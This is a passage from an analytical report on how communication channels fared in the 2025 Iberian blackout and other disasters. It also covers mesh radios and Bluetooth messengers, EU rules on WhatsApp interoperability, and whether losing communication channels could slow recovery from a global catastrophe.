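At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the electricity grid failed across mainland Spain and Portugal, and many places had no power for about ten hours. Spanish investigators ruled out a cyberattack and blamed technical and planning errors (Blackburn, 2025, *Spain says April's blackout was caused by multiple technical failures*). The blackout severely tested fallbacks because home broadband, mobile networks and digital landlines all need electricity.

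### The Iberian blackout, hour by hour

Home broadband failed first in the April 2025 power outage in Portugal and Spain. People turned to their mobile phones, and traffic on one Portuguese mobile network more than doubled, according to Cloudflare's *How the April 28, 2025, power outage in Portugal and Spain* (2025). The masts had to carry this extra load on battery power.

The network-testing company Ookla collects signal readings from phones, which give a good estimate of how many users had no service at all. Kehoe's *How Spain’s Mobile Networks Performed During the Iberian Grid Collapse* (2025) analyses the Spanish readings, and Kehoe's *From Vulnerability to Resilience* (2025) analyses the Portuguese ones. The table combines both with Cloudflare's traffic figures and gives all times in Spanish time.

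| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:33 | The grid fails. Internet traffic drops at once by about 60% in Spain and by half in Portugal |
| 13:00 | Small city masts with little or no battery have gone off |
| 14:30 | About 12% of users on the worst-hit Spanish network have no service, and over 10% of all users in Portugal |
| 16:30 | More than 90% of users of DIGI, the newest Portuguese network, have no service |
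| 17:30 | Internet traffic is about 80% below normal in Spain and 90% in Portugal |
| 20:30 | Almost 70% of Vodafone's Portuguese users have no service |
| 21:00–22:00 | The worst hour in Spain: more than half of users have no service in many regions |

Masts failed in waves because operators had fitted them with batteries of different sizes. Losses in Spain slowed after the first two hours, which suggests that the remaining masts had batteries for four to six hours. These ran out in the evening, shortly before the power came back. *Only 4 substations to be connected at 10:00 p.m* (2025), from the Portuguese grid operator REN, reports that about 2.5 million customers had been reconnected by 23:00 Spanish time. By 06:00 Spain had restored more than 99.5% of its supply, according to Smartgridsinfo (2025), but in parts of Andalusia more than half of mobile users were still without service.

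In Portugal, the share of users who lost service varied widely between operators. MEO had large batteries at many sites, and just over 16% of its users had no service at the worst point. The figure was nearly 30% for NOS, almost 70% for Vodafone and over 90% for DIGI, whose network stayed down for more than a day. Kehoe suspects that DIGI's central equipment in Lisbon failed as well as its masts. The differences were smaller in Spain, where about a third of the worst-hit operator's users nationally seem to have lost service.

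These figures understate the problem, because a phone with a signal could still fail to make a call. Portuguese operators fell back on 2G and 4G, which use less power and cover more ground from each mast. This kept calls and texts available in more places, but capacity was so low that many attempts failed, according to *The blackout that left millions unreachable across the Iberian Peninsula*, by the Portuguese research institute INESC TEC.

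According to Lusa's *Portugal* (2025), the country's regulator found that access to the emergency number, 112, was "severely restricted" from landlines but worked wherever at least one mobile network was up. The emergency services had trouble with their own radio network, SIRESP. Its 550 base stations have batteries, but there are only about two dozen mobile generators, and crews could not get to every station in time.

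*How RIS Saw the Iberian Power Outage* (Aben and de Kock, 2025) found no significant change in the monitored connections between networks during the outage, although people at home had no internet. A messaging company in Madrid could have kept its servers running all day and still been unable to reach many of its users.

### How people got the news

INESC TEC reports that FM radio had no apparent failures in Portugal. The main public station covers the country with about 40 transmitters, and the largest have generators. A mobile operator may need 5,000 masts to cover the same area, and can't give each one a generator. A small battery radio can run for 50 hours on two batteries.

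Spain's state polling institute, CIS, surveyed 1,752 people about the blackout of 28 April 2025 for its *Encuesta flash sobre el apagón eléctrico del 28 de abril* (2025). During the blackout, 62.1% of respondents listened to the radio, and nearly 90% of those listeners thought the information was good. About half of respondents (49.6%) already had a battery radio at home, and another 3.3% bought or borrowed one that day. Since more people listened than had a battery radio, some probably used a car radio or listened with neighbours.

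Owning a radio did not mean using it. Among people aged 75 and over, 59.9% had one but only 46.7% listened to any radio. Among people aged 25 to 34, only 40.3% had one but 62.6% listened. Over a third of all listeners took more than two hours to tune in, which would have been too late for an urgent warning.

People could learn from the radio what had happened to the grid, but not whether their children were safe. In the survey, 55.5% of respondents named telephones as one of the two things they had missed most, about twice as many as named the internet.

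Spain plans to require bigger batteries to keep mobile networks running during blackouts. The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *Óscar López anuncia que el Gobierno obligará a mantener la cobertura móvil* (2026) announced in June that operators would have to maintain coverage for four hours for 75% of the population, starting with 50% in the first year. Control centres whose failure could affect the whole country would need 24 hours of backup power. Telecompaper's *Spain to require anti-blackout batteries guaranteeing 75% mobile coverage* reported that the government had originally wanted to cover 85% of people. By late October the cabinet had not yet approved the decree, which would let operators share the cost with the companies that own the masts, according to El Español's *El nuevo decreto anti-apagones permitirá que las 'telecos' compartan con las torreras*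 (2026).

Four hours would have lasted until about 16:30 on the day of the blackout. The rule would have given people an afternoon to find each other, but it would not have prevented the losses that evening. It should help with short power cuts, which are much more common.

### Radio after hurricanes

Hurricanes can cut off phones for weeks, so they are a harder test than a one-day power cut. When Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico in September 2017, about 95% of the island's mobile sites went out of service. The AM station WAPA was one of very few that stayed on the air and became a main source of news. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, however, only 4 of the 41 radio stations in the New Orleans area were still broadcasting.

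Amateur radio can also carry messages in both directions. The American Red Cross asked for 50 amateur operators to go to Puerto Rico, and 22 went. They sent out lists of survivors so relatives could learn who was safe, and helped the electricity company pass messages between its sites. After Hurricane Helene hit western North Carolina in September 2024, an amateur relay station on Mount Mitchell kept working when mobile and broadband networks failed across the mountains. Operators used it for days to report blocked roads, ask for supplies and arrange checks on people nobody had heard from. Residents without licences could listen in on cheap receivers.

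In both places a few trained people passed on messages for many more who had no radio. This works well for a request such as "the clinic needs insulin", but 22 operators could not replace private conversation for an island of more than three million people. It is also hard to say how often amateur radio succeeds, because the accounts come mostly from volunteers and local news, and nobody has counted the requests that never got through.

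Amateur radio operators need electricity too. In *When the Lights Went Out*, Hohlfeld used a website that logs amateur signals to track activity during the Iberian blackout, and found that some operators came back on the air as they regained power. To keep transmitting in a blackout, a home station needs a backup power source such as a car battery. Some researchers propose a global short-wave backup for much larger disasters.

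### Text radios and how much they can carry

Meshtastic is free software for small radios that send text messages without phone masts or the internet. The radios cost about €20, use less than a watt and need no licence. They use LoRa (short for "long range"), a technique that sends data very slowly so that a distant receiver can distinguish it from noise. The user types on a phone connected to the radio by Bluetooth. Any other radio that receives the message can repeat it, normally up to three times in a chain, which extends its range.

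Radios within range of each other share one channel, and if two transmit at the same moment, both messages may be lost. At 1 kilobit per second, which is close to Meshtastic's standard setting, a 200-byte message (1,600 bits, or about two sentences) takes 1.6 seconds to send. If 20 radios within range each repeat it once, the repeats take 32 seconds.

The channel can then carry at most about 112 such messages an hour. In a group of 40 people, each could send fewer than three an hour. In a district of 10,000, each person could send one message every three to four days.

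| What someone wants to send | Time on the channel if sent once | Time for 20 repeats |
|---|---|---|
| "Safe at Anna's" and a street name (25 bytes) | 0.2 seconds | 4 seconds |
| A two-sentence message (200 bytes) | 1.6 seconds | 32 seconds |
| A list of patients and medicines (5 kilobytes) | 40 seconds | 13 minutes |
| One minute of ordinary mobile speech (12 kilobits per second) | 12 minutes | 4 hours |
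| A small photograph (200 kilobytes) | 27 minutes | 9 hours |

These times leave out addresses and other technical data, so real messages take longer. Collisions lower the limit further. If radios transmitted at random without listening first, they could in theory use at most about 18% of the channel's capacity, or around 20 two-sentence messages an hour. Meshtastic does better because its radios wait for a quiet moment and usually stay silent if they hear another radio repeat the message first. With five repeats instead of 20, a message takes 8 seconds and the channel can carry 450 an hour. But two radios on opposite sides of a hill may not hear each other and can still transmit at the same time.

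A network like this can carry short reports, requests for help and "I'm safe" messages for a few dozen people. It cannot carry calls or photographs, and it would overload if a whole town used it to chat. A faster setting adds capacity but shortens the range.

### The Amsterdam Internet Resiliency Club

The Internet Resiliency Club in Amsterdam has chosen a purpose small enough for such a network. The systems engineer Valerie Aurora co-founded the club so that people who know how to repair the internet can reach each other when it is down. Engineers at Rogers and Meta had struggled to reach each other during outages.

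Aurora, in *Start your own Internet Resiliency Club*, rejected amateur radio as "too expensive, time-consuming, and power-hungry". An amateur has to pass an exam and buy a more powerful radio, while a volunteer can use a Meshtastic radio the same day and run it on a power bank or a small solar panel. Meshtastic makes sense for a club whose members are busy and live in one city, but it would have been a poor choice for a valley in North Carolina where operators needed to talk to people several mountains away.

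In a later talk, *How to start your own Internet Resiliency Club*, Aurora said the club had almost 40 members and met every month. Running it takes one or two hours a week and about €200, most of which the organiser gets back when members pay for their radios. The city government is paying for a trial at a community centre, where residents will learn to use the radios.

Members have sent each other messages over Meshtastic, but it is unreliable in Amsterdam. It worked well at a hacker camp, where many radios were close together, so Aurora concludes that the city needs more radios. This may be right while the network is sparse, because each new radio gives a message another route. Once every message already has a route, extra radios mostly repeat messages that would have arrived anyway and use up the channel's capacity.

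A rival system called MeshCore reduces repeated transmissions by letting only chosen radios pass messages on. Aurora considers it more reliable on an ordinary day but worse in a disaster, since a blackout may shut down the radios that everyone else depends on. MeshCore's Dutch network already has congestion problems.

### Bluetooth apps in protests and shutdowns

Bluetooth messengers such as Bitchat need no extra radio, but a phone can reach only other phones within a few dozen metres. Reports of success usually cite downloads. FireChat gained about 100,000 users in roughly a day during Hong Kong's protests in 2014. In February 2021, Bridgefy's makers reported 600,000 downloads within hours of the military coup in Myanmar. People in Nepal downloaded Bitchat nearly 50,000 times in one day in September 2025, after the government blocked most social media.

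None of these figures shows that a message arrived. Someone may download an app, find nobody nearby and never open it again. FireChat also worked over the internet, which stayed on for most people in Hong Kong, so busy chat rooms there were not evidence that Bluetooth was carrying the messages. Deliveries are hard to count because messages sent directly between phones leave no record on a central server. EFF says people used Bitchat "with some success" during Iran's shutdown in January 2026, but gives no figures.

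A rough estimate suggests that these apps can work in dense crowds but would often fail across a city. Bridgefy's 600,000 downloads in Myanmar were equal to about 1% of the population. Suppose 1% of people have the app and Bluetooth reaches 30 metres in every direction, covering about 2,800 square metres. In a crowd with one person per square metre, each user has about 28 other users in range, which is plenty for passing messages along. In a city with 10,000 people per square kilometre, only about 28 people are in range, and the chance that at least one of them has the app is roughly one in four. Most messages would stay on the sender's phone unless the sender later walked past another user.

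A Bluetooth app therefore works best at a protest and close to its worst for a family spread across a blacked-out city. Limits on what apps can do in the background, particularly on iPhones, make messages even less likely to get through.

Protesters also need to know who else can read their messages. In 2020 researchers at Royal Holloway, University of London, found that an attacker could read private messages on Bridgefy, impersonate users and shut down the network with a single malicious message. Bridgefy's makers later added stronger encryption, but people in Hong Kong had already used the app during the 2019 protests.

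Briar, an older and more careful app, is hard to use and almost nobody has it installed, according to EFF. A messenger that people already use every day would avoid these problems, and EFF suggests that WhatsApp or Signal could switch to Bluetooth when the internet fails.

### What households can keep ready

The Nordic governments ask households to prepare for several days without outside help. In November 2024 Sweden began posting a printed booklet, *In case of crisis or war*, to more than five million homes. It advises people to prepare to manage for a week and to keep a power bank, important phone numbers on paper, and a radio that runs on batteries, sunlight or a hand crank. Norway also recommends a week, and tells people to get a digital (DAB) radio because its national stations left FM in 2017. Finland recommends three days and published its new guide only online, so people who want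 it in a blackout have to print or save it beforehand.

This advice is cheap to follow. A crank radio usually costs between €20 and €50, and the list of phone numbers costs nothing. But a radio is useless if it can't receive local broadcasts, so someone who moves from Sweden to Norway may have to buy another.

Spain had no comparable campaign before its blackout, but 34.3% of people said they already had an emergency kit at home, according to CIS's *88.2% positively valued civic behavior during the blackout* (2025). Many of these households had probably put theirs together for other reasons, since the European Union had recommended such kits only a month earlier.

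### Why drills matter

Drills reveal problems that a list of equipment cannot. In September 2020 Germany held its first national warning day since reunification. The authorities sent so many alerts at once that the main message reached users of the official warning app about half an hour late. The delay was embarrassing but put nobody in danger. In Japan, people can practice on the first and fifteenth of every month with a telephone service for leaving messages for relatives after a disaster. American amateur radio operators spend a weekend each June operating away from their usual stations, many on generators or batteries.

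Regular testing makes a backup generator more likely to work in an emergency. Suppose a generator develops a hidden fault once every five years on average, and staff repair any fault they find. An emergency will come, on average, halfway between tests, so the chance of an undiscovered fault is roughly half the testing interval divided by five years. With monthly tests this is under 1%, and with yearly tests about 9%. A generator that nobody has tested for ten years has an 86% chance of being broken. With a second generator, also untested for ten years, there would still be a 75% chance that neither worked.

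A test also has to resemble the emergency. Hohlfeld reports that during the Iberian blackout, the backup generators at a large data centre began to fail several hours after the power went off. This disturbed global internet routing more than the national power failure had. A monthly ten-minute test of the generators might not have revealed the problem.

### Mobile networks that keep working when cut off

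A flood or a cut cable can leave a town's mobile masts standing but disconnected from the rest of the network. Phones still have a signal, but two neighbours connected to the same mast can't call each other. *Making Cellular Networks Crisis-Proof* (Janzen and Hollick, 2025) calls such an area an "island" and explains what would have to change for its network to keep working.

Every 5G network has a core, a set of programs that identify users and direct their calls and data. Operators usually run it in a few central places. They can already put the part that carries data in each region, but a phone must first contact the part that decides who may connect. Most programs in that part keep no lasting records, so an operator could run copies of them anywhere. A few store information such as subscribers' identities and the operator's rules, and copies of these must be kept synchronised. Phone calls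 and texts depend on another system, which is usually centralised too.

The apps also need local servers. A large messenger may have servers in several countries and keep working if any one of them fails, but it may have none on the island. A local standby server would help only after someone switched it on, and the staff who know how may be off the island. A server that ran locally all the time could continue without interruption, but it would cost more.

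Janzen and Hollick think the main obstacle to networks that can operate as islands is that the work is complicated and operators get no reward for it. They hope 6G, the next generation of mobile networks, will have this ability. In *6G Resilience*, Alves, Mahmood and colleagues (2025) also want such networks, and note that the industry's standards process has not yet made resilience a core requirement.

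Janzen and Hollick describe an earlier survey of smartphone users in German cities that found strong support for the idea. Respondents preferred to keep using their everyday apps in a crisis rather than switch to special ones. A few feared that governments could isolate a region more easily if its network could run independently. Iran's long shutdown relied on a domestic network, so this fear is reasonable.

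Local cores would have done little for most people in the Iberian blackout, because the usual problem was that masts had no electricity. They would help more, if some masts survived, in a disaster like the German floods of 2021, which destroyed cables and other internet equipment in the Ahr valley.

### Are idle backups worth the money?

Backups cost money every year and may never be needed. Ofcom estimates that one hour of backup power at British masts would cost up to £1.8 billion, because thousands of sites need equipment. Alves and colleagues cite studies in which resilient infrastructure returns up to €4 for every €1 invested, but they don't name the studies, and "up to" gives only the best case. Expensive equipment can also fail when it is needed, as the data centre's generators did.

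Everyday channels avoid some of these problems because people already know how to use their usual messenger and notice within minutes if it breaks. FM radio has a similar advantage, since stations broadcast all day and listeners would complain if a transmitter went off. A Bluetooth mode inside WhatsApp would spare people from finding and installing a new app during a shutdown.

But everyday use tests a channel only under everyday conditions. Spaniards had used their mobile networks constantly until 12:33 on the day of the blackout, yet that had not tested how long the networks' batteries would last. WhatsApp's Bluetooth mode would also be idle on most days, so it would still need drills.

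INESC TEC proposes a compromise in which Portugal's mobile operators and their regulator choose a limited number of large masts that together cover the country at low speed. These would have backup power closer to the standard of the FM transmitters, and customers of any operator could use them in an emergency. Operators would not have to buy generators for thousands of smaller sites. The masts would carry ordinary traffic the rest of the time, so engineers would notice most faults early. INESC TEC gives no cost for the plan. The masts would become overloaded quickly if everyone tried to call at once, so operators would probably have to limit them to texts and emergency calls.

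## Can open standards and interoperability rules restore choice?

If phone masts served every operator's customers, phones would keep working when one operator failed. Similarly, if messaging apps could exchange messages with each other, someone who left WhatsApp or lost their account could still write to the friends who stayed. In the ten-friends example, this would remove the network effect that keeps everyone on the old app, so the first friend to leave would gain £2 without losing anything.

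### Three ways to connect two messengers

One way to connect two services is a common protocol, a published set of rules that both follow so their servers can pass messages to each other. Email works like this, and so does Matrix, an open standard for chat launched in 2014. Anyone can run a Matrix server. An address such as @anna:example.org identifies the user and the server that hosts her account. Each service has to implement the protocol only once, instead of building a separate connection to every other service.

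Alternatively, one company can keep its own system and publish an interface that other services can use to connect to it, as WhatsApp has done in Europe. In the process Meta (2024) describes, the outside service signs a digital token to confirm that a user owns a particular name or email address. The user's app presents the token to WhatsApp's server, which checks the signature and gives the user an internal identifier. The app can then encrypt messages so that only the recipient's app can read them, and send them in WhatsApp's format.

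A bridge is a program that translates between two services, usually by signing in to an account on each. The services don't have to cooperate, but the bridge has to decrypt each message and encrypt it again for the other side, so whoever runs it can read every message it carries. In 2022 Matrix's developers suggested running bridges on the user's own phone or computer. This keeps the decrypted messages private, but the device has to stay on for the bridge to work.

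Unofficial connections to a platform last only as long as its owner tolerates them. In December 2023 a company called Beeper released an Android app that could send messages through Apple's iMessage. Apple blocked it within days, citing risks to users' security.

| Method | End-to-end encryption | Identity | Spam control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common protocol | Works if both apps also use the same encryption | Each server vouches for its own users | A server can block other servers, but sees little of how their users behave |
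| Published interface | Works, on the owner's terms | The outside service vouches for its users and the owner checks | The owner sees more if outside apps connect to it directly |
| Bridge | Broken at the bridge | The bridge acts through an account on each service | Bridge accounts can look like spammers because software runs them |

Meta wants outside apps to connect directly to its servers, mainly to control spam. Each person's app must open its own connection, so a spammer who pretends to be a thousand people needs a thousand connections. Meta (2026) also lets a partner put its own server in between, which gives the partner more control but hides the individual connections from WhatsApp. The partner's server can see who is writing to whom and when, though it can't read the messages.

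### What EU law requires of WhatsApp

Meta published its interface because of the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that sets special duties for very large platforms. Article 7 requires covered messaging services to connect, free of charge, with any provider in the EU that makes a reasonable request. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has applied this rule only to Meta's WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger. In February 2024 it decided not to designate Apple's iMessage under the DMA. Other providers may ask to connect but don't have to.

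The European Commission's *Messaging Interoperability* gives the deadlines. Once a function is due, Meta has three months to fulfil a request for it.

| Function | WhatsApp | Messenger |
|---|---|---|
| Messages, photos and files between two people | March 2024 | September 2024 |
| Group chats | September 2025 | September 2025 |
| Voice and video calls | September 2027 | September 2027 |

No outside app connected to WhatsApp until November 2025, 20 months after the first deadline. Meta's *Messaging Interoperability* (2025) named two start-ups as partners: BirdyChat, a Latvian messenger for work, and Haiket, which specialises in voice messages. A European Commission staff paper lists both as launched that month. But in March 2026 Meta's compliance report still described Haiket as being in advanced testing, and a reviewer for the Swiss retailer Digitec could only join Haiket's waiting list.

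BirdyChat opened to everyone in Europe in May 2026. According to PPC Land (2026), the company said that it had 50,000 people on its waiting list and that about 40 million WhatsApp users would see a banner for BirdyChat in their settings. These figures measure interest or publicity. Nobody has published the number of people who send messages between the two apps.

On 4 December 2026 Meta opened WhatsApp groups to outside apps. Stan (2026), in *WhatsApp users in Europe can now join group chats from another app*, reported that only BirdyChat, now called Balsio, supports them so far. GeekRadar's *WhatsApp opens group chats to Balsio in Europe. Here's what members share* (2026) lists the limits. A group with users of both apps can have at most 20 members and can't make calls. Balsio users can receive voice notes but not send them. Everyone in the group can see the WhatsApp members' phone numbers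 and the Balsio members' email addresses.

The biggest obstacle is probably that WhatsApp keeps third-party chats off until each user turns them on. If a random 10% of WhatsApp users did so, a Balsio user would have a one in a thousand chance of being able to start a group with three particular WhatsApp friends. In the ten-friends example, leaving WhatsApp without the others would be worthwhile only if at least eight of the other nine had turned third-party chats on. Meta can defend this default because people who chose WhatsApp did not ask to hear from strangers on other apps, but it removes most of the benefit of interoperability for anyone who wants to leave.

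Commission staff said in April 2026 that the two launches confirmed demand for interoperability, but that it was too soon to judge the rule's effect. The launches are stronger evidence of demand from start-ups than from WhatsApp's users. Other messaging companies had expressed interest but not connected. In its *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), the European Commission decided against extending the rule to social networks for now, partly because a study it had commissioned found limited demand and greater technical difficulty.

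Ordinary competition law can sometimes work faster. In June 2026 the European Commission (2026) ordered Meta to let rival AI assistants back onto WhatsApp while an antitrust case continued, and Stan reports that Meta had five working days to comply. The order required Meta to restore access it had recently withdrawn, which is much easier than building a secure connection between two messengers.

### How RCS connected iPhones and Android phones

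RCS, the successor to SMS that Apple adopted in 2024, has connected many more people. iPhone and Android owners use it through their phone's built-in messaging app, and their contacts don't have to install anything or agree to third-party chats. Google said in May 2025 that Americans were sending more than a billion RCS messages a day, although this total includes messages between two Android phones.

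Apple did not explain why it decided to support RCS after years of refusing. Regulators may have influenced it. When Apple announced the change in November 2023, the Commission was still deciding whether to designate iMessage, and China was planning to require RCS on new 5G phones.

The 2024 version of RCS lacked the end-to-end encryption between iPhones and Android phones that WhatsApp offered. In March 2025 the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body, published an encrypted version. It uses Messaging Layer Security, an open standard for encrypting group chats that internet engineers completed in 2023. Apple began testing encrypted RCS with Android phones in February 2026. Work on RCS started in 2007, so the industry took 18 years to agree on encryption between different companies' apps.

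### Can a federated system change fast enough?

Moxie Marlinspike, who created Signal, predicted this kind of delay in his 2016 essay *Reflections: The ecosystem is moving*. WhatsApp had just given more than a billion people end-to-end encryption by updating its own software, while email providers could still read most email. A company that controls every app and server can improve them all together, but in a federated system each server operator and app developer has to adopt a change separately. XMPP allows extensions, but Marlinspike pointed out that a new feature is of little use to someone whose friends' apps don't support it.

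He also doubted that people need federation to be free to leave. He argued that a new messenger can quickly find people's contacts because they own their phone's address book, and that dissatisfied users can set up a rival if a company publishes its software, as Signal does. In both cases he underestimated the coordination problem. A new app can find the friends who have already installed it, but users would still have to persuade the others to join, and a rival built from Signal's software would start without Signal's users.

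Matthew Hodgson, a co-founder of Matrix, replied in 2020 with *On Privacy versus Freedom*. He accepted that a decentralised system is harder to build but maintained that it can keep improving. He also argued that a central service makes all its users trust one organisation, which can fail, change its terms or come under government pressure. Matrix's main app began encrypting new private chats by default that May, six years after the network's launch. WhatsApp had finished encrypting its chats seven years after its own launch, though it had far more users to switch to encryption.

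Matrix gives each chat room a version number, so a room can adopt new rules without waiting for the whole network. Its developers used this in August 2025 to fix two serious flaws in the protocol. Federation slowed the repair because they worked privately for weeks with the makers of several server programs so that all of them could release updates on the same day. Existing rooms still had to upgrade to get the full protection.

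Email can change too, usually when its largest hosts insist. In February 2024 Google and Yahoo began requiring anyone who sends bulk mail to their users to prove which domain it comes from. Most bulk senders had to comply because so many of their readers used Gmail or Yahoo. An open standard may change fastest when a few companies dominate it, which weakens one of the main reasons for wanting one.

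### Does forced connection make messages less safe?

Encryption protects a message on its way between two phones, but WhatsApp can't control what another company's app does with it on arrival. Meta says it therefore can't make the same promise about third-party chats as about its own. Each connection also gives another company some information about who is talking to whom. The cryptographer Steven Bellovin argued in 2022 that two different encryption designs can't simply be joined, so one side would have to make major changes.

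Some of WhatsApp's most security-conscious rivals have refused to connect with it. Signal and the Swiss messenger Threema both said before the 2024 deadline that connecting would mean lowering their privacy standards. People who choose Signal for its strong privacy therefore can't use it to reach WhatsApp users.

The International Center for Law & Economics' *Network Effects and Interoperability* adds that connected systems give attackers more ways in, and compares mandatory interoperability to making everyone's door keys interchangeable. The comparison does not fit Article 7, because a partner has to match WhatsApp's level of encryption and its app gets no key to anyone else's conversations. The app can expose only the chats that its own users take part in, and WhatsApp users can already expose their own chats by sharing screenshots.

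The think tank's economic objection is stronger. If people can install several messengers for free, an interoperability mandate may bring little benefit to offset its security risks. This is true of two friends who both like trying new apps, but less true of a parent whose child's school uses only WhatsApp, because installing other apps doesn't help the parent reach the school.

Whether interoperability makes people less safe also depends on what they would use instead. A mixed chat with a poorly designed app offers less protection than Signal but more than SMS, which has no end-to-end encryption.

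### Why open standards still leave a few companies in charge

Email runs on open standards, yet Google and Microsoft receive the mail for roughly half of the domains in the sample described earlier. Marlinspike ran his own mail server but wrote that every email he sent or received seemed to have Gmail at the other end. Users can't choose their friends' hosts, so leaving Google does not keep their email off its servers. RCS has a similar weakness. The standard belongs to the whole industry, but the three largest American operators all run it on Google's servers.

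People can also leave an open standard for a closed service. *Democratizing Measurement of Critical Mobile Infrastructure* (Gegenhuber, 2026) describes control over mobile communication as moving from many separate phone companies to a few global platforms such as WhatsApp. The standards for calls and texts stayed open throughout. The dissertation is mainly about security and does not measure this shift, but its findings illustrate one consequence. Gegenhuber found leaks in widely used messengers that would let an attacker silently monitor a user's activity. A flaw like this in WhatsApp can affect users in every country, while a badly configured phone company mostly endangers its own customers.

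Mastodon, a social network made up of thousands of independently run servers, is a good test of interoperability because users can change provider and still reach each other. In *Does Digital Platform Interoperability Deliver on Its Expectations?*, Riederle (2026) analysed posts in which users explained why they had changed servers, and concluded that interoperability is necessary for real choice but not enough. Some features did not work fully across servers, users had trouble finding out how servers differed, and moving still had drawbacks. For example, users who move can bring their followers but not their old posts.

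The servers competed on quality and on how their owners governed them, rather than becoming interchangeable as some critics of common standards had feared. Riederle's study is qualitative and covers people who switched and wrote about it, so it can't show how many others wanted to move and gave up. Those who gave up may have faced greater obstacles than the people he studied.

Mastodon users who switch servers also need their old server's help to bring their followers with them. In February 2024, the Taliban-run authority that controls Afghan web addresses suspended the domain of the server queer.af. Users who had not yet moved lost the easy way to take their followers along. People most need a portability tool when their provider disappears or turns hostile, but a tool that depends on that provider is least useful in those cases.

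### Governments that have changed suppliers

Public bodies can avoid much of the coordination problem because they can tell thousands of staff to move on the same day. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein, which has gone further than most, finished moving more than 40,000 mailboxes from Microsoft's email software to the open-source programs Open-Xchange and Thunderbird in October 2025, after six months of work. Staff could still exchange email with people who use Microsoft.

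During the move, some emails arrived late or were inaccessible to staff. Judges complained that the problems were disrupting the courts, and the digital minister, Dirk Schrödter, apologised to employees. By December 2025 the state had replaced Microsoft Office with the free suite LibreOffice on nearly 80% of its computers outside the tax administration. Many of the rest ran specialist programs that work only with Word or Excel. An opposition politician said that far fewer than 80% of employees could now do their jobs properly.

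The ministry expected to save more than €15 million in licence fees in 2026, against a one-off cost of €9 million that year. These figures don't appear to include staff time. If 30,000 employees each lost eight hours to the change, at €50 an hour, that would add €12 million, and the savings wouldn't exceed the costs until 2027. But the savings recur every year, and most of the disruption should be temporary.

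Munich's experience shows the risk of declaring success too early. The city moved about 15,000 computers to Linux, an open-source operating system, between 2004 and 2013, but voted in 2017 to return to Windows. People involved still disagree about whether the software or a change of political leadership caused the reversal.

Institutions also leave proprietary software for reasons besides cost. The International Criminal Court, whose prosecutor lost his Microsoft account because of American sanctions, said in 2025 that it would switch to a German open-source office suite. Austria's armed forces moved about 16,000 computers to LibreOffice and said they wanted control over their own systems more than lower costs.

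In 2019 France launched Tchap, a messenger for civil servants built on the Matrix standard. It has given the government independence from WhatsApp, and each ministry can use its own server. But the network is closed to ordinary Matrix users, so a citizen still can't use a Matrix account to write to a French official.

### Which failures does interoperability help with?

Interoperability helps most when a provider fails or turns against its users but the network itself still works. In September 2025, a storage failure took matrix.org, the largest public Matrix server, offline for about a day. People with accounts there lost service, but those on other servers could still talk to each other.

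Europe's version of interoperability gives much less protection against outages because every message between Balsio and WhatsApp passes through WhatsApp's servers. During a WhatsApp outage, Balsio users cannot message any of their WhatsApp contacts. Chats between the two apps also depend on Balsio's systems, so they are likely to be unavailable for longer than chats within either app.

| What goes wrong | Email or Matrix | WhatsApp's connection to outside apps |
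|---|---|---|
| A provider closes someone's account | They can join another server and write to the same people | They can join a connected app, but reach only WhatsApp contacts who allow third-party chats |
| The largest provider has an outage | People on other servers can still reach each other | Nobody can reach WhatsApp users |
| A store removes one app | Another app may work with the same account | They need a different connected app and a new account |
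| A government cuts international links | Servers inside the country can keep working | Chats with WhatsApp users stop if its servers are abroad |
| The power or local network fails | No help | No help |

A user who has lost an account also has to tell people their new address. They can do this within minutes if they keep their contacts' addresses outside the app, but if their only list was in the lost account, they may be unable to reach those contacts even on an open network.

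In the Iberian blackout, sharing phone masts between networks would have helped more than connecting messaging apps, because a Vodafone customer in Portugal could then have used a MEO mast that still had working batteries.

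## Could this matter for the long-term future?

Most of the failures described so far ended within days or months, and life then went on much as before. Longtermists, who give great weight to people not yet born, worry most about permanent harm, such as human extinction or a tyranny that nobody can overthrow. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a communications failure, or even an unprecedented global disaster, does not automatically lead to extinction. Anyone who predicts a permanent outcome also has to explain why people could not repair the damage or adapt to it.

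Lost communication options might contribute to permanent harm by slowing recovery from a huge disaster, or by helping a ruler to stay in power.

### Would lost channels stop the world from recovering?

The argument about recovery has four premises:

1. A disaster disables electricity or the internet across continents for months.
2. People have no other way to coordinate over long distances.
3. Recovery is therefore much slower, or fails.
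4. This does permanent damage to humanity's prospects.

A disaster on this scale is possible, but nobody knows how likely it is. A solar storm can drive currents through long power lines and destroy transformers, which may take months or years to replace. The largest storm on record, the Carrington event of 1859, damaged telegraph lines. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) cites one study that puts the annual chance of a storm that size at 0.033%, and another that puts the chance of a storm 20 times as powerful at 0.1%, which would implausibly make the larger storm three times as likely. Denkenberger and colleagues found no estimates for a global cyberattack, or for several nuclear weapons exploding high in the atmosphere and destroying electronics with electromagnetic pulses.

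Smaller storms can be very expensive without threatening civilisation. A storm in 1989 blacked out Quebec for about nine hours. *Major Space Weather Risks Identified via Coupled Physics-Engineering-Economic Modeling* (2024) cites an analysis in which a similar storm costs the world up to $3.4 trillion, or 5.6% of its economic output. That would be a severe recession, but people would recover from it.

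Some people could still coordinate by short-wave radio, which needs no equipment between the two ends. Denkenberger and colleagues estimate that about 1.5 million amateurs worldwide could have short-wave stations. PITG's *Further and Safer* (2025) describes a short-wave system from the group Rhizomatica that sends digital messages over hundreds of kilometres. But nobody knows how many amateur stations have their own power, or how many are unplugged and so safe from an electromagnetic pulse.

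Communications also depend on electricity more than electricity depends on public communications. *A Review of Community-Centric Power System Resilience* (2025) cites a statistical analysis of recovery after hurricanes, which found that telecoms relied on the return of power for 93% of their restoration. Mobile service in parts of Spain also returned later than electricity after the Iberian blackout. Grid engineers usually have their own communication links, so they can work without WhatsApp. But a much longer blackout could exhaust the batteries on those links too, and engineers have to coordinate closely to restart a dead grid.

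Preparation might still speed up recovery. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) simulates civilisations that collapse and rebuild, and assumes that people can change how long recovery takes, for example by storing essential knowledge. A civilisation that functions for 1,000 years and then takes 100 years to recover is functioning about 91% of the time. Halving the recovery time raises this to about 95%. The simulations can't show how much a radio network would shorten recovery.

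### How likely is a permanent collapse?

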